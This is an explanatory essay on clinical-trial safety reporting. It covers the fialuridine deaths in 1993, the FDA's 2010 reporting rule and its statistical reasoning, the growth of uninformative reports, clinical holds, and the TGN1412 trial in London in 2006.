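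The United States has its own annual report, but FDA accepts the international version, the development safety update report, instead. A company running trials on both continents can write one report for both regulators. Carla's hepatitis, which was too predictable for an expedited report, would appear in the annual report as a serious reaction, and David's heart attack would be counted in the total of serious events.

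## The fialuridine deaths and the difficulty of recognising a drug's harm

Deadlines for safety reports have no effect until somebody suspects the drug. In 1993, five people died in a trial of fialuridine, an experimental treatment for hepatitis B. Five people in earlier studies had died of liver failure or an inflamed pancreas after taking fialuridine or a close chemical relative, and their doctors had attributed each death to something else. The FDA concluded that sponsors should report far more. An Institute of Medicine committee, which reviewed the trials at the government's request, doubted that more reports would have saved anyone.

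### Fifteen patients

Hepatitis B is a virus that infects the liver. Most adults who catch it recover, but in some the infection becomes chronic and can lead to liver failure or cancer. In 1993 the only approved drug was interferon, which patients had to inject and controlled the virus in about a third of them. Fialuridine was a drug they could take by mouth. It resembles a building block of DNA, so the virus takes it up while copying itself and the copying fails.

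NIH gave the drug to 24 patients for four weeks in 1992. Virus levels in their blood fell sharply and the side effects were mild, but in most patients the virus came back. Jay Hoofnagle, the liver specialist in charge, hoped a longer course would clear the virus permanently. He planned a new 24-week trial, sponsored by the drug company Eli Lilly. According to the Institute of Medicine, ten patients began treatment between 23 March and 21 April 1993, and five more in June. Eleven of the fifteen had taken fialuridine in the 1992 trial.

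For about two months the patients had only fairly mild side effects. By early June, the first ten had more nausea, vomiting and cramps. The doctors lowered some doses, and three patients stopped taking the drug. On 22 June the investigators discussed these problems with Lilly and decided to continue for another week. The drug seemed to be working very well, as the virus had declined in all ten patients and was undetectable in six.

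Three days later, one of the patients who had stopped went to an emergency room in Virginia, 17 days after his last dose. His liver was failing and he had lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that occurs when cells cannot produce energy normally. Hoofnagle halted the trial the next day and called everyone back to NIH. *And Then the Patients Suddenly Started Dying* (Schwartz, 1993), a *Washington Post* article, reports that Hoofnagle persuaded police to break into one patient's house to find out where the man had gone.

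Seven of the first ten patients developed liver failure over the following weeks, although they had all stopped taking the drug. One man had no new complaints on 26 June and his liver was still working well, but he died on 16 July. Five patients received liver transplants, and two of them survived. Five patients died in all, the last on 31 August. None of the patients who had started the drug in June became seriously ill.

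Researchers later found that fialuridine gets into the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. This probably explains the lactic acidosis and the damage to so many organs, though the Institute of Medicine wanted further studies to confirm it. Yale researcher Yung-Chi Cheng had warned in 1991 that some drugs of this type might cause delayed damage to mitochondria. Hoofnagle told Schwartz he had not seen Cheng's work until the crisis began.

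### Ten events with ten other explanations

Before the 1993 trial, 79 people had taken fialuridine, or a drug that the body converts into it, in three studies. After the deaths, the FDA set up an internal task force to search these studies' records for liver and pancreas problems within six months of a patient's last dose. It found ten cases, five of them fatal. The Institute of Medicine confirms that the investigators and sponsors had not attributed any of the ten to the drug.

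| Study | Patients | Planned treatment | Events the task force found | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90, patients with HIV and another virus | 12 | 4 weeks | 1 | 1 |
| 1990–92, patients with HIV, most of whom also had hepatitis B | 43 | 2 weeks, repeated for four patients | 4 | 3 |
| 1992, patients with hepatitis B only | 24 | 4 weeks | 5 | 1 |

The standard blood test for liver damage was one source of confusion. Injured liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, so a rise in these enzymes is usually a bad sign. In hepatitis B, however, it can be a good sign, because the immune system destroys infected liver cells as it clears the virus. Doctors call this temporary rise a flare. In the 1992 trial, nine patients lost all detectable virus and eight of them had a flare, so the investigators took the rises as evidence that the drug worked. The plan for the 1993 trial included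 rules for reducing the dose because of nausea or muscle aches, but none for rises in liver enzymes. The investigators, the sponsors and FDA had discussed this at length and feared that such a rule would make doctors stop a treatment that was working.

The timing was misleading too. Drugs that injure the liver usually do so while the patient is taking them, but people who had taken fialuridine fell ill weeks or months after their last dose. By then many were on other medicines. One man who died of pancreatitis was taking didanosine, an HIV drug well known to inflame the pancreas. Another who died of liver failure had three hepatitis viruses. These other explanations were sensible. When the Institute reviewed the cases with full knowledge of what fialuridine could do, it still considered most of them more likely than the drug.

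The exception was a 59-year-old man known as patient 4D, who took the drug for four weeks in August 1992. Two months later he had a bloated abdomen and nerve damage. Surgeons removed his gallbladder but found no gallstones. He then developed severe acidosis and an inflamed pancreas, and he died in January 1993. A liver sample taken during the operation showed little fat, whereas the autopsy showed a great deal. The damage seemed to have begun after the surgery, which suggested that the anaesthetic or one of his other medicines had caused it. The Institute now regards his as the first clear case of fialuridine poisoning.

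The investigators discussed patient 4D's death with the sponsor, outside pathologists, their ethics board and FDA before they began the new trial. The consent form did not list death as a risk, but the investigators told the new patients that he had died and that fialuridine might have been the cause. They halted the trial quickly in June because the man in the emergency room had the same unusual acidosis as patient 4D.

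### Whether to presume that the drug is guilty

FDA's task force thought the investigators had erred by explaining the cases one at a time. Nobody had looked at all the deaths and serious illnesses together and asked whether the drug might have caused them, and the rules did not require anyone to do so. The task force therefore recommended that sponsors regularly review every serious event across all their studies of a drug (a cumulative analysis) and start by assuming that the drug caused them all (a worst-case analysis).

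FDA's *Adverse Experience Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1994) turned these recommendations into a proposed rule. Every six months, the sponsor would send FDA a report on all deaths, serious adverse events and cases in which a patient left a study because of an adverse event. The report would have to cover studies anywhere in the world and include events that nobody blamed on the drug. The sponsor would then try to refute the presumption that the drug had caused these events, using evidence such as autopsies or how often the same illness occurs without the drug. FDA recommended that at least one person who had not worked on the study help with the analysis. Sponsors would also have to estimate in advance how many patients would die from the disease itself. If more patients died than that, the sponsor would have to presume a link to the drug and send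 a safety report.

The Institute of Medicine agreed that sponsors should collect all adverse events and look for unexpected trends, and suggested doing this in the annual report. But it strongly opposed the worst-case presumption, partly because of how the task force had treated liver enzymes. The task force had counted any rise to more than three times a patient's starting level as a sign of drug injury, and about three in ten of the 79 patients had such a rise. Yet the patients who died in 1993 mostly had small rises. In the man who died on 16 July, the main enzyme had fallen from about 140 units to 59 by the time he stopped treatment. The Institute argued that anyone who had halted the research because of the enzymes would have relied on "an erroneous inference".

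This objection is right about the general rule, but it gives slightly too little weight to the fialuridine case, in which even a mistaken alarm in 1992 would have saved five lives. As a general policy, though, the same alarm would have stopped good hepatitis drugs that cause flares, and it could have missed another drug that poisons the liver without raising the enzymes much.

The Institute was also concerned more broadly about research on deadly diseases, because patients with cancer or AIDS often get worse or die whatever drug they take. The longer researchers follow them, the more such events they will record, and a worst-case analysis would initially count all of them against the drug. The Institute thought that most approved medicines for serious diseases would look bad if judged this way. It wanted researchers to try the method first on similar patients who were not taking an experimental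 drug.

FDA could reply that a sponsor with good evidence could rebut its presumption. But the fialuridine studies lacked such evidence, because none of them had a comparison group of untreated patients. Without one, it is often impossible to show whether the disease or the drug caused a death, so the result would depend on which side had to prove its case. The worst-case approach is more reasonable when a trial has a comparison group, or when patients with the disease rarely die during the study period.

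The Institute also tested whether the proposed estimates of expected deaths would have helped to reveal the drug's harm. It assumed that, without the drug, 10 to 20 per cent of the patients with HIV and 2 to 4 per cent of those with hepatitis B alone would have died each year. It then compared these rates with the deaths in each study. Only the 1993 trial gave convincing evidence of harm, and all the deaths in that trial occurred after Hoofnagle had stopped it.

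The calculation left out patient 4D because it counted only deaths within 26 weeks of enrolment, and the Institute placed his in the 27th. Including him would have made little difference. At the rates the Institute assumed for hepatitis B, the chance of at least one death among 24 patients in half a year is between 21 and 38 per cent. The more serious limitation is that a count of deaths leaves out how people died, and patient 4D's combination of acidosis, nerve damage, pancreatitis and a fatty liver was very unusual.

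### The fate of the six-monthly reports

The Institute of Medicine feared that FDA's proposal would produce "a flood" of reports without making patients safer. Investigators already seemed to be sending ethics boards more reports after the fialuridine deaths, so that nobody could later accuse them of leaving something out. A board that receives hundreds of reports about events unrelated to the drug may stop reading them carefully. An inexperienced board may overreact and end a useful study. Moving from annual to six-monthly reports would also double the number that FDA had to review. The Institute thought the shorter interval should apply only to truly new compounds about which little was known.

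Most other commenters also opposed the proposal, arguing that the existing rules protected people in all but the most unusual cases. FDA withdrew the six-monthly report and the changes to trial design in *Expedited Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1997), and promised guidance instead. The task force's ideas still had a lasting influence. *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* (2016), an article in the journal *Drug Safety*, finds the same thinking in the 2010 rule, which requires sponsors to report what they find in aggregate analyses.

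### The healthy volunteer in Indianapolis

While the NIH trial was starting, Lilly was giving small doses of fialuridine to 16 healthy volunteers at its research unit in Indianapolis. Two of them had large rises in liver enzymes. Neither had hepatitis B, so these rises could not have been flares of the disease.

The consumer group Public Citizen (1993) accused Lilly of a cover-up. In a letter to FDA's commissioner, it wrote that a volunteer had spent four weeks in hospital because of liver damage after only two doses. At the time, Lilly had to report serious and unexpected reactions within ten days, but according to the group it did not tell FDA about this one until 27 July, a month after the NIH trial had stopped. Public Citizen believed Lilly should have halted that trial at the end of March, when three of the five patients who died had not yet taken any fialuridine in it. The group also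 argued that enzyme rises in a few monkeys should have alerted researchers years earlier, but FDA's task force, an NIH panel and the Institute of Medicine found nothing in the animal studies that pointed to liver damage.

The Institute described the volunteer's case differently. He felt well throughout, and the investigators took him off the drug and encouraged him to stay for observation at the unit, where all the volunteers were already living. His enzymes returned to normal within five weeks of his last dose. He had taken 10 milligrams in total, while patients in earlier trials had taken between 100 and more than 1,000 with no apparent liver damage. The Institute thought Lilly had responded adequately, and found no negligence by any sponsor or investigator.

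Whether Lilly had to report the case depended largely on whether this stay counted as hospitalisation, which would have made the event serious. Public Citizen's letter is evidence of a late report but not of intent to hide it, so "cover-up" goes too far. The group also had no good basis for being certain that the news would have ended the trial, since FDA might well have made the same argument about the small dose as the Institute did. But Lilly should have told FDA and NIH promptly even if the law did not clearly require it. The volunteers provided the only evidence of a liver reaction that neither the disease nor another medicine could explain, and NIH was still enrolling patients in early April.

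### What more reporting could have changed

The FDA disagreed internally about what the investigators should have reported. In May 1994 its compliance office sent warning letters to four scientists and to the two companies that had sponsored the trials. The office held, among other things, that the enzyme rises in patients were serious and unexpected events, which had to be reported in writing within ten days. But the FDA reviewers who oversaw fialuridine had long known that the investigators regarded these rises as a good sign, and had not objected. A faster report would therefore have gone to reviewers who shared the investigators' mistake. The Institute of Medicine's *Ancillary Issues Raised During The Period Following The H3x-Mc-Pppc Trial*, a chapter of its review, criticises the compliance office for leaving those reviewers out of its audit. The NIH panel called the deaths apparently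 "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994).

That verdict is too generous, because a cumulative review could have revealed what the individual cases did not. In the second study, four patients took a second course of fialuridine after the virus returned. Three of them died within six months of their last dose, and the fourth went into hospital with an inflamed pancreas. Public Citizen pointed out that this was especially relevant to the 1993 trial, in which most patients were also taking the drug for a second time. If 20 per cent of such patients would have died within a year anyway, the highest rate the Institute considered, the chance of at least three out of four dying within six months would be less than 1 in 200.

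The figure exaggerates the evidence, since it singles out these four patients after the fact and at least some of them were sicker than average. Their illnesses also lacked the acidosis and fatty liver seen in the later deaths. Still, the evidence should have made FDA and the investigators think hard before giving ten people a second, much longer course. They could not have seen the whole pattern at the time, because one of the three men died after his study's follow-up had ended and the investigators did not hear about it until July 1993. A duty to follow patients for longer and to report every death, whatever the suspected cause, would have given them the missing case.

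Reporting can also protect patients elsewhere once somebody has recognised the danger. In 1993 Lilly was running another trial of fialuridine, in Texas and Massachusetts, and stopped it as soon as it heard what had happened at NIH. Five patients in that trial had taken the drug for 16 to 55 days. One later developed nerve damage that the Institute attributed to fialuridine, but none had liver failure. At NIH, the same doctors had dealt with both patient 4D and the man in the emergency room, so they could connect the two cases from memory. If the second patient had fallen ill in Texas, his doctors would have needed a written account of patient 4D's symptoms, including that nobody could explain them.

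No report sent after 25 June could have helped the seven patients at NIH who had already taken too much of the drug. Fewer patients would have taken too much if NIH had started them more gradually. In the 1992 trial, it had tested each dose on a small group before trying the next. In 1993, most of the patients had taken fialuridine before and the doctors knew them well, so ten patients started within a month. The Institute recommended that researchers planning long trials consider whether they have enough evidence of safety to enrol many patients at once. If NIH had started three patients in March and waited until July to enrol the others, fialuridine could have killed at most three people in that trial.

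## Too many reports, and the US rule of 2010

After the fialuridine deaths, FDA wanted sponsors to suspect their drugs more readily, but by 2010 it wanted them to send fewer reports. Companies were sending urgent reports about serious events that the patients' age or illness could easily explain, and FDA had come to believe that these reports made real dangers harder to find.

### Where the extra reports came from

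FDA had partly caused the problem. Sponsors had to report a serious, unexpected event if there was a "reasonable possibility" that the drug had caused it. As *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* recounts, FDA told sponsors in 1997 that it expected a report whenever "the causal relationship cannot be ruled out", and in 2003 it proposed adding those words to the rule. Under that test, the company in the arthritis trial would have to report David's heart attack.

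*New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* attributes the large numbers of reports from sponsors, often sent without enough context, to the vague threshold. According to FDA, companies warned that the 2003 proposal would add to the problem, with industry estimates that it could multiply the number of reports by between two and ten.

Commenters expected staff to spend their time investigating false leads instead of looking for real ones. They thought doctors and ethics boards, already overloaded, might become less alert. Sponsors would also have to find out what almost every seriously ill patient had taken, which would undermine blinded trials. To avoid this, some sponsors might stop enrolling patients with serious medical conditions, and the trials would then provide less evidence about how the drug affects such people. Only three comments supported the proposed definition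 as suitably cautious.

In *Investigators' Experience With Expedited Safety Reports Prior to the FDA's Final IND*, Kramer, Vock and colleagues (2014) studied the burden that safety reports placed on trial sites before the 2010 rule. They asked investigators to time how long they spent on each report, and to look back over three months of reports to see how these had affected the trial. If a report went to 1,500 sites and each site spent ten minutes on it, the total would be 250 hours of staff time. That time would be well spent on a report that prevents a death, but wasted on one that describes a single elderly man's heart attack.

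### What the 2010 rule changed

FDA accepted most of the criticism. In the 2010 rule, it dropped the phrase "cannot be ruled out" and required evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event. It explained that reports without such evidence create "noise" and can delay the discovery of a safety signal, an early indication that a drug may be doing harm.

Whether this raised the standard depends on the comparison. FDA wrote that the basis for judging causation had not changed from the previous rule. Slides published by CTTI (2021), a partnership to improve clinical trials, describe the new rule as setting a "higher threshold" for sponsors. The slides are closer to what a company would have experienced. The old regulation never contained the words "cannot be ruled out", but a sponsor that had followed FDA's 1997 advice now needed positive evidence before it reported.

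The bigger practical change concerned illnesses that are common among the patients in a trial regardless of which treatment they receive. FDA encouraged sponsors to list these "anticipated events" in the trial plan and stop sending expedited reports about single cases. Instead, the sponsor compares how often the events occur in treated patients and in a control group. If an event is more frequent among treated patients, the sponsor must report that finding.

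FDA wanted the list of anticipated events to be short. In a long osteoporosis trial in elderly people, for example, a sponsor could reasonably list heart attacks but not acute narrow-angle glaucoma, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye that is relatively rare even at that age. One commenter feared that the arrangement would give companies a loophole for underreporting. FDA replied that naming the events in advance would make sponsors watch them more closely. This is plausible, but only if somebody counts the events, whereas a duty to report each case at least leaves a record outside the company.

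The 2010 rule did, however, increase reporting from bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. These studies are small and brief and usually involve healthy volunteers, so serious illness is very unusual. The rule therefore requires a report of every serious adverse event in such studies in the United States, even if the event is expected and nobody suspects the drug. FDA thought this would produce only about 200 reports a year.

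The two policies are consistent because a single case reveals more about a drug when the same event would rarely have happened without it. One heart attack in a healthy 25-year-old is informative, but one in a 78-year-old means little until someone compares it with other cases.

### Twelve heart attacks against four

Suppose 500 patients in the arthritis trial take the drug and 500 take a placebo. After a year, 12 patients on the drug, including David, and four on the placebo have had heart attacks. Each of their doctors has seen one elderly person have a heart attack, and none has a good reason to blame the drug.

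If the drug has no effect on the heart, each heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group, like the toss of a coin. Sixteen tosses can fall in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. The number of ways in which at least 12 of the 16 fall in the treated group is

1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1 = 2,517,

where the terms count the ways of getting exactly 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16. The probability of a split at least this lopsided towards treatment is therefore 2,517 / 65,536, or about 0.04. This is not the probability that the drug is harmless, which also depends on what else is known about it. But a harmless drug would produce such a result only about once in 26 trials, so the company should take it seriously.

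Twelve separate reports would not have given FDA this information. The agency would have received nothing about the four patients on placebo, because a placebo case does not qualify for an expedited report. The reports by themselves also would not have shown how many people were in each group. A reviewer therefore could not have told from them whether 12 heart attacks were more than expected among elderly patients.

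The figure of 0.04 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company will be watching for more than heart attacks. Suppose it counts 20 kinds of event, including heart attacks, strokes, falls and pneumonia, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of producing a false alarm. The chance that the drug will appear to cause at least one of them, even if it causes none, is then 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

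Checking the data repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the company first compares the groups after eight heart attacks, and treats seven or more in the treated group as a warning. It checks again after 16 and treats 12 or more as a warning. Each check has a false-alarm rate of just under 4 per cent, but the chance that a harmless drug triggers at least one of the two warnings is about 6 per cent. Further checks would raise that chance.

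Requiring a more lopsided split before raising the alarm would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss dangerous drugs more often. Even the present threshold misses many. If the arthritis drug doubled the risk of a heart attack, each heart attack would have about a two-in-three chance of occurring in the treated group. Among 16 heart attacks, a split of 12 to 4 or worse would then appear only about 34 per cent of the time, so the company would miss the doubled risk in about two trials out of three.

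No single cut-off solves this, and the 2010 rule does not set one. The company has to look at other evidence, such as whether the drug raises blood pressure, whether patients on higher doses have more heart attacks, and whether the same difference appears in another trial. A difference of 12 to 4 with a plausible biological explanation deserves a report, but the same difference in broken wrists might reasonably wait for more data if the drug has no known effect on bones or balance.

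### Comparing groups without spoiling the trial

Someone has to know which patients took the drug to discover that the split is 12 to 4. Regularly comparing the groups puts the trial at greater risk than unblinding an occasional case, because anyone who sees the comparison learns how the whole trial is going.

One solution is to give the job to people who do nothing else in the trial. FDA suggested in 2010 that an independent data monitoring committee could periodically examine the unblinded events from all the studies of a drug, while the investigators and patients remained blinded. But it also said most studies do not need such a committee, which means many sponsors would have to find someone else.

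Alternatively, the company can start by counting heart attacks in both groups together, without learning who took what. If it expected eight among 1,000 patients of this age and sees 16, it has a good reason to ask a separate team to unblind the cases. If the true average were eight, chance would produce at least 16 less than 1 per cent of the time.

This method keeps the trial blind but is less sensitive, because the placebo patients dilute the effect. In the example, the treated group had three times as many heart attacks as the placebo group, but the total was only twice what the company expected. If the drug had raised the risk by half, the total would have been about ten heart attacks instead of the expected eight, and nobody would have noticed.

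The method also depends on a good estimate of how many events to expect. A sponsor that sets the estimate too high will overlook a real problem. *Identifying Anticipated Events of Future Clinical Trials by Leveraging Data from the Placebo Arms of Completed Trials* (2020) uses data from earlier trials, since their placebo patients had similar illnesses but did not take the drug. *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (2020) lists serious events to anticipate in people with lung cancer. Such shared lists would also make it harder for a company to add events that it would prefer not to report.

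### The reports kept coming

FDA hoped the rule would reduce the number of useless reports, but it seems not to have done so in cancer research. Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, found that the agency's cancer office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014. The number per IND rose slightly after FDA published the rule.

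They also examined 160 reports, chosen at random from those the office received in 2015. Only 22, or 14 per cent, were informative. The office was receiving about 70 reports every working day, so if that share was typical, about ten of them were informative. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly have been between about 9 and 20 per cent. Cancer is also a hard case, because the patients are often very ill and many will get worse whatever they take. Other FDA offices may therefore have received fewer uninformative reports.

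According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), 54 per cent of the reports failed because they described reactions already listed as expected. Only 38 reports passed all three tests, and 16 of these concerned anticipated events, which left the 22 informative ones. By subtraction, about 36 reports must have failed only because the event was not serious or there was too little evidence that the drug caused it.

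The 2010 rule therefore left the largest source of useless reports almost untouched, despite its effort to explain causation. A sponsor can usually tell whether a reaction is on its own list of expected reactions without difficult medical judgement. More than half of the reports were about reactions already on that list, so confusion about causation cannot be the main explanation for the useless reports.

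Fear is a more likely reason for sending too many reports. A company that leaves out a report may have to explain itself to FDA or a court if the patient's illness later proves important, but it risks little by sending one too many. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, mentioned "anxiety over not reporting something" in WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022), although he did not consider it the main reason. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

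Jarow and colleagues blamed liability too, along with unclear thresholds for reporting aggregate findings and differences between countries' rules. In the EU, one doctor's suspicion is enough to require a report, so a company running trials on both continents may find it simpler to send the same report to everyone. That would be sensible for the company, but FDA would receive a report that sponsors are not supposed to send under its own rule.

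### Fifteen years of guidance

The 2010 rule required sponsors to compare groups but gave them little practical help. FDA's 2012 guidance explained the rule, and a 2015 draft dealt mainly with aggregate analysis. Companies responded with concerns about how to carry out these assessments, according to RAPS's *FDA releases new draft guidance on sponsor role for safety reporting requirements*.

FDA tried again in June 2021 with a draft that combined the two documents. According to FDA staff, the new material covered how to pool data from several studies, when a difference between groups is large enough to report, who should review the data, and what happens when they unblind it. The 12 heart attacks raised these same questions, and by then sponsors had been required to answer them for ten years.

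FDA published the final version in December 2025 and withdrew the 2012 guidance at the same time. It revised its advice on aggregate analysis to reduce the need for unblinding, and added advice for rare diseases and small research programmes, where there may never be enough cases for a useful comparison. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026), a comparison of five regulators, interprets the final guidance as confirming that sponsors must keep assessing serious events in aggregate across a drug's whole development. That duty comes from the 2010 rule. FDA's guidance is not binding, and a sponsor may use another method that satisfies the law.

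### The case for reporting too much

It may seem right to accept many useless reports to avoid missing one that matters, because a useless report wastes some time and a missing one can lead to deaths. The argument is strongest early in a drug's development. In a trial of 40 people, two unexplained deaths may be all the evidence there is, and no statistical comparison will settle what caused them. A high threshold for reporting also leaves the decision to the company, which would rather believe its drug is safe. FDA acknowledged in 2010 that reporting too little can delay the discovery of a new risk, just as reporting too much can.

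But an extra report can protect patients only if someone recognises what it means, which becomes less likely as useless reports accumulate. For common illnesses, individual reports also can't show whether the drug is raising the number of cases. The 12 heart attacks are alarming only when compared with the four in the placebo group, so a regulator that wants to catch such harms should ask for counts from both groups.

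Better technology weakens the objection to large numbers of reports. In Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*, an FDA official, Dr Chuk, predicted that electronic reports would help the agency detect real signals and identify uninformative reports. A computer can sort 70 reports a day without becoming careless, which is more than most ethics boards can do, or a doctor who has ten patients and is sent reports about other people's. It would therefore make sense to let sponsors send more reports to FDA than to doctors and ethics boards. FDA's 2010 rule allowed this for follow-up reports that contain only minor new details, which sponsors must send to the agency but need not send to investigators.

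## How a regulator can watch a trial without stopping it

After a safety report, doctors keep giving the drug unless the sponsor or the regulator stops the trial, and a worrying finding often leads only to a new warning in the consent form or a lower dose. A sponsor can therefore report bad news without giving up its research, and the regulator can follow the drug while the evidence is still unclear. But someone has to act quickly when the danger is serious. In London in 2006 and in Rennes, France, in 2016, researchers gave experimental drugs to whole groups of healthy volunteers before anyone understood what the drugs were doing to them.

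### Permission to start

In the United States, a trial can start after 30 days unless FDA imposes a clinical hold. FDA reviewers can comment on the plan before or after the trial starts, but under the eCFR rules their comments are only advice unless they come with a hold order. The sponsor may ignore the advice, but this would usually be unwise because FDA can then impose a hold.

In the EU, a sponsor cannot start a trial until the national authorities authorise it. *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), the French government's inquiry into the Rennes trial, recounts that the sponsor applied on 30 April 2015 and received permission on 26 June. During those eight weeks the French medicines agency, ANSM, asked several times for more information, including data on whether the drug affected enzymes other than its target.

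Under the US default, the FDA cannot delay a trial by being slow. Prior authorisation gives the regulator more control, but it helps only if reviewers recognise a dangerous plan. Regulators had authorised both the London and Rennes trials.

### From advice to a shutdown

Suppose FDA has just received the reports on Emma and Frank, the two patients in the invented arthritis trial who ruptured tendons. The company will probably act first. It might warn the other patients, lower the dose, or exclude people who already have weak tendons. FDA may suggest further changes. If the company refuses and FDA thinks the risk is unreasonable, the agency can impose a hold.

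A hold can cover all the studies under an IND or only some. With a partial hold, FDA might stop the company from giving the highest dose but allow the lower ones. When FDA places an ongoing study on hold, no new patients may start the drug. Those already taking it should stop, unless FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. For a patient whose cancer is shrinking, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing.

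FDA can impose a hold on a study in any phase for these reasons:

- The study exposes people to an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators lack the training or experience to run it.
- The investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or missing something important.
- The sponsor has not provided enough information to judge the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the sponsor has excluded men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or a future child. There are exceptions to this ground, for example if another study accepts such patients.

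From Phase 2 onwards, FDA can also hold a study that is clearly too poorly designed to meet its aims. The most important word in the list is "unreasonable". FDA does not have to stop a trial merely because the drug is dangerous, since almost every cancer drug is. A one-in-a-hundred chance of liver failure might be reasonable for patients who would otherwise die within months, but not for people with sore knees.

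FDA must normally try to settle the problem with the sponsor before it imposes a hold. In guidance published in 2000, FDA wrote that discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those about how closely doctors monitor the patients. If patients are in immediate and serious danger, FDA can skip the discussion and order the hold by telephone. It then has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing.

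FDA can also use holds when an investigator commits misconduct. FDA's *Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* explains that formal action against the investigator may take too long to protect patients. In the meantime, the agency can hold the study in which the misconduct happened and other studies involving the same investigator.

To lift a hold, the sponsor has to correct the problem or persuade FDA that the trial can safely proceed. FDA has 30 days to reply once it has a complete response. If it misses this deadline, the trial stays on hold until FDA agrees that it may resume, whereas a new trial may begin if FDA says nothing. The stricter rule for holds makes sense because FDA has already identified a particular problem, and the sponsor is in the best position to fix it. A sponsor that disagrees with the hold can ask FDA to reconsider.

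The last step is termination, which ends every trial under the IND. FDA usually proposes it first and gives the sponsor 30 days to respond, but must terminate the IND at once if continuing would put people in immediate and substantial danger. The grounds in eCFR's *Termination* include failing to report serious and unexpected reactions promptly and making false statements to FDA about important facts. Because concealing a harm could end the whole programme, sponsors have a good reason to report it even though they may well have to change the trial, provided they think FDA might find out.

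### When the sponsor has to stop by itself

A sponsor that determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the affected trials without waiting for FDA. eCFR's *Review of ongoing investigations* requires it to stop them as soon as possible and within five working days, and to tell FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has ever taken part. The five days start only when the sponsor decides that the trials should stop, so it can postpone the deadline by postponing the decision, as it can with the 15-day reports.

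European sponsors and investigators can take urgent safety measures without prior approval. They must then notify the national authorities within seven days, according to the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Reporting requirements for ongoing Clinical Trials after approval*. A sponsor that halts a trial for safety reasons needs the authorities' approval to restart it, and must explain what it found and how it will reduce the risk. If the trial does not restart within two years, it normally counts as terminated. National authorities can also suspend a trial, withdraw its authorisation, or require the sponsor to change it.

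In larger trials, the sponsor often relies on an independent data monitoring committee, which can recommend changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor decides whether to do so. Because the committee sees the results for both treated and untreated patients, it may recognise a danger before FDA does. How well it protects patients depends on its independence. Bird, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that the safety committee in a Phase 1 trial does not have to be independent. In the Rennes trial, it consisted of people from the two companies involved.

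### How often trials stop

Most trials in the United States start without a hold. In the 2013 financial year, FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold during the first 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. The most common reasons for a hold were problems with how the company made the drug, followed by problems with the trial plan and then with the animal studies. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples, including impurities that might harm patients, a drug that breaks down before the trial ends, and animal tests that do not support the planned dose.

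The figures for cancer drugs are similar. Awesome Capital's *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024) describes an FDA analysis of 956 products submitted between 2014 and 2017, of which 75 went on hold. Two-thirds of these holds came before the first trial in people began. The article also cites FDA totals obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, which show 747 holds in 2022, compared with an average of 664 a year from 2017 to 2021. Holds increased by 66 per cent between 2014 and 2021, but applications increased by 43 per cent, so holds per application rose by only about 16 per cent.

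These numbers leave out the problems that FDA and the sponsor settled by talking, so they understate FDA's influence. They also don't include a count of the holds that followed a safety report. But they suggest that FDA mostly uses holds to correct a plan before anyone takes the drug, and much less often to interrupt research already under way.

Safety is also an uncommon reason for trials to end early. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to classify 28,561 stopped trials on the US registry. About 3.4 per cent (977) had stopped because of safety or side effects, while more than a third had failed to recruit enough people. Stopping for safety was more common in Phase 1 than in later phases. Sponsors wrote the explanations themselves, and some may have preferred to blame recruitment, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of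 it.

### London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to alter the immune system. On 13 March 2006, the research company Parexel, working for the German firm TeGenero, gave it to six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London and gave a placebo to two other men. The six were the first people to take the drug. Within hours, all of them were gravely ill with a cytokine release storm, in which the immune system floods the body with signalling chemicals. They narrowly survived. Day (2006) writes in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* that all six suffered multiple organ failure.

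The researchers had known that such a reaction was possible but thought it unlikely. According to Bird and colleagues, the British regulator and the ethics committee had let Parexel wait only ten minutes between volunteers. At that pace, eight people could receive their doses in 70 minutes, which left very little time to see what happened to the first.

Reporting worked well in this case. BioWorld reported at the time that the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, suspended the trial the day after the men took the drug. Parexel said it had informed the agency immediately. But the six men had already received their doses, so the report could not help them. If Parexel had treated one man and waited until the next day to treat the others, the drug would probably have harmed only him.

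The MHRA concluded that the cause was "an unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans", according to BioWorld. The government also asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate, and the group made 22 recommendations. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, it wanted researchers to give new drugs to one person at a time, observe each person before treating the next, and choose cautious starting doses for high-risk drugs. FDA's examples of reasons for a hold now include a similar mistake, dosing everyone at the same time when a drug could well cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

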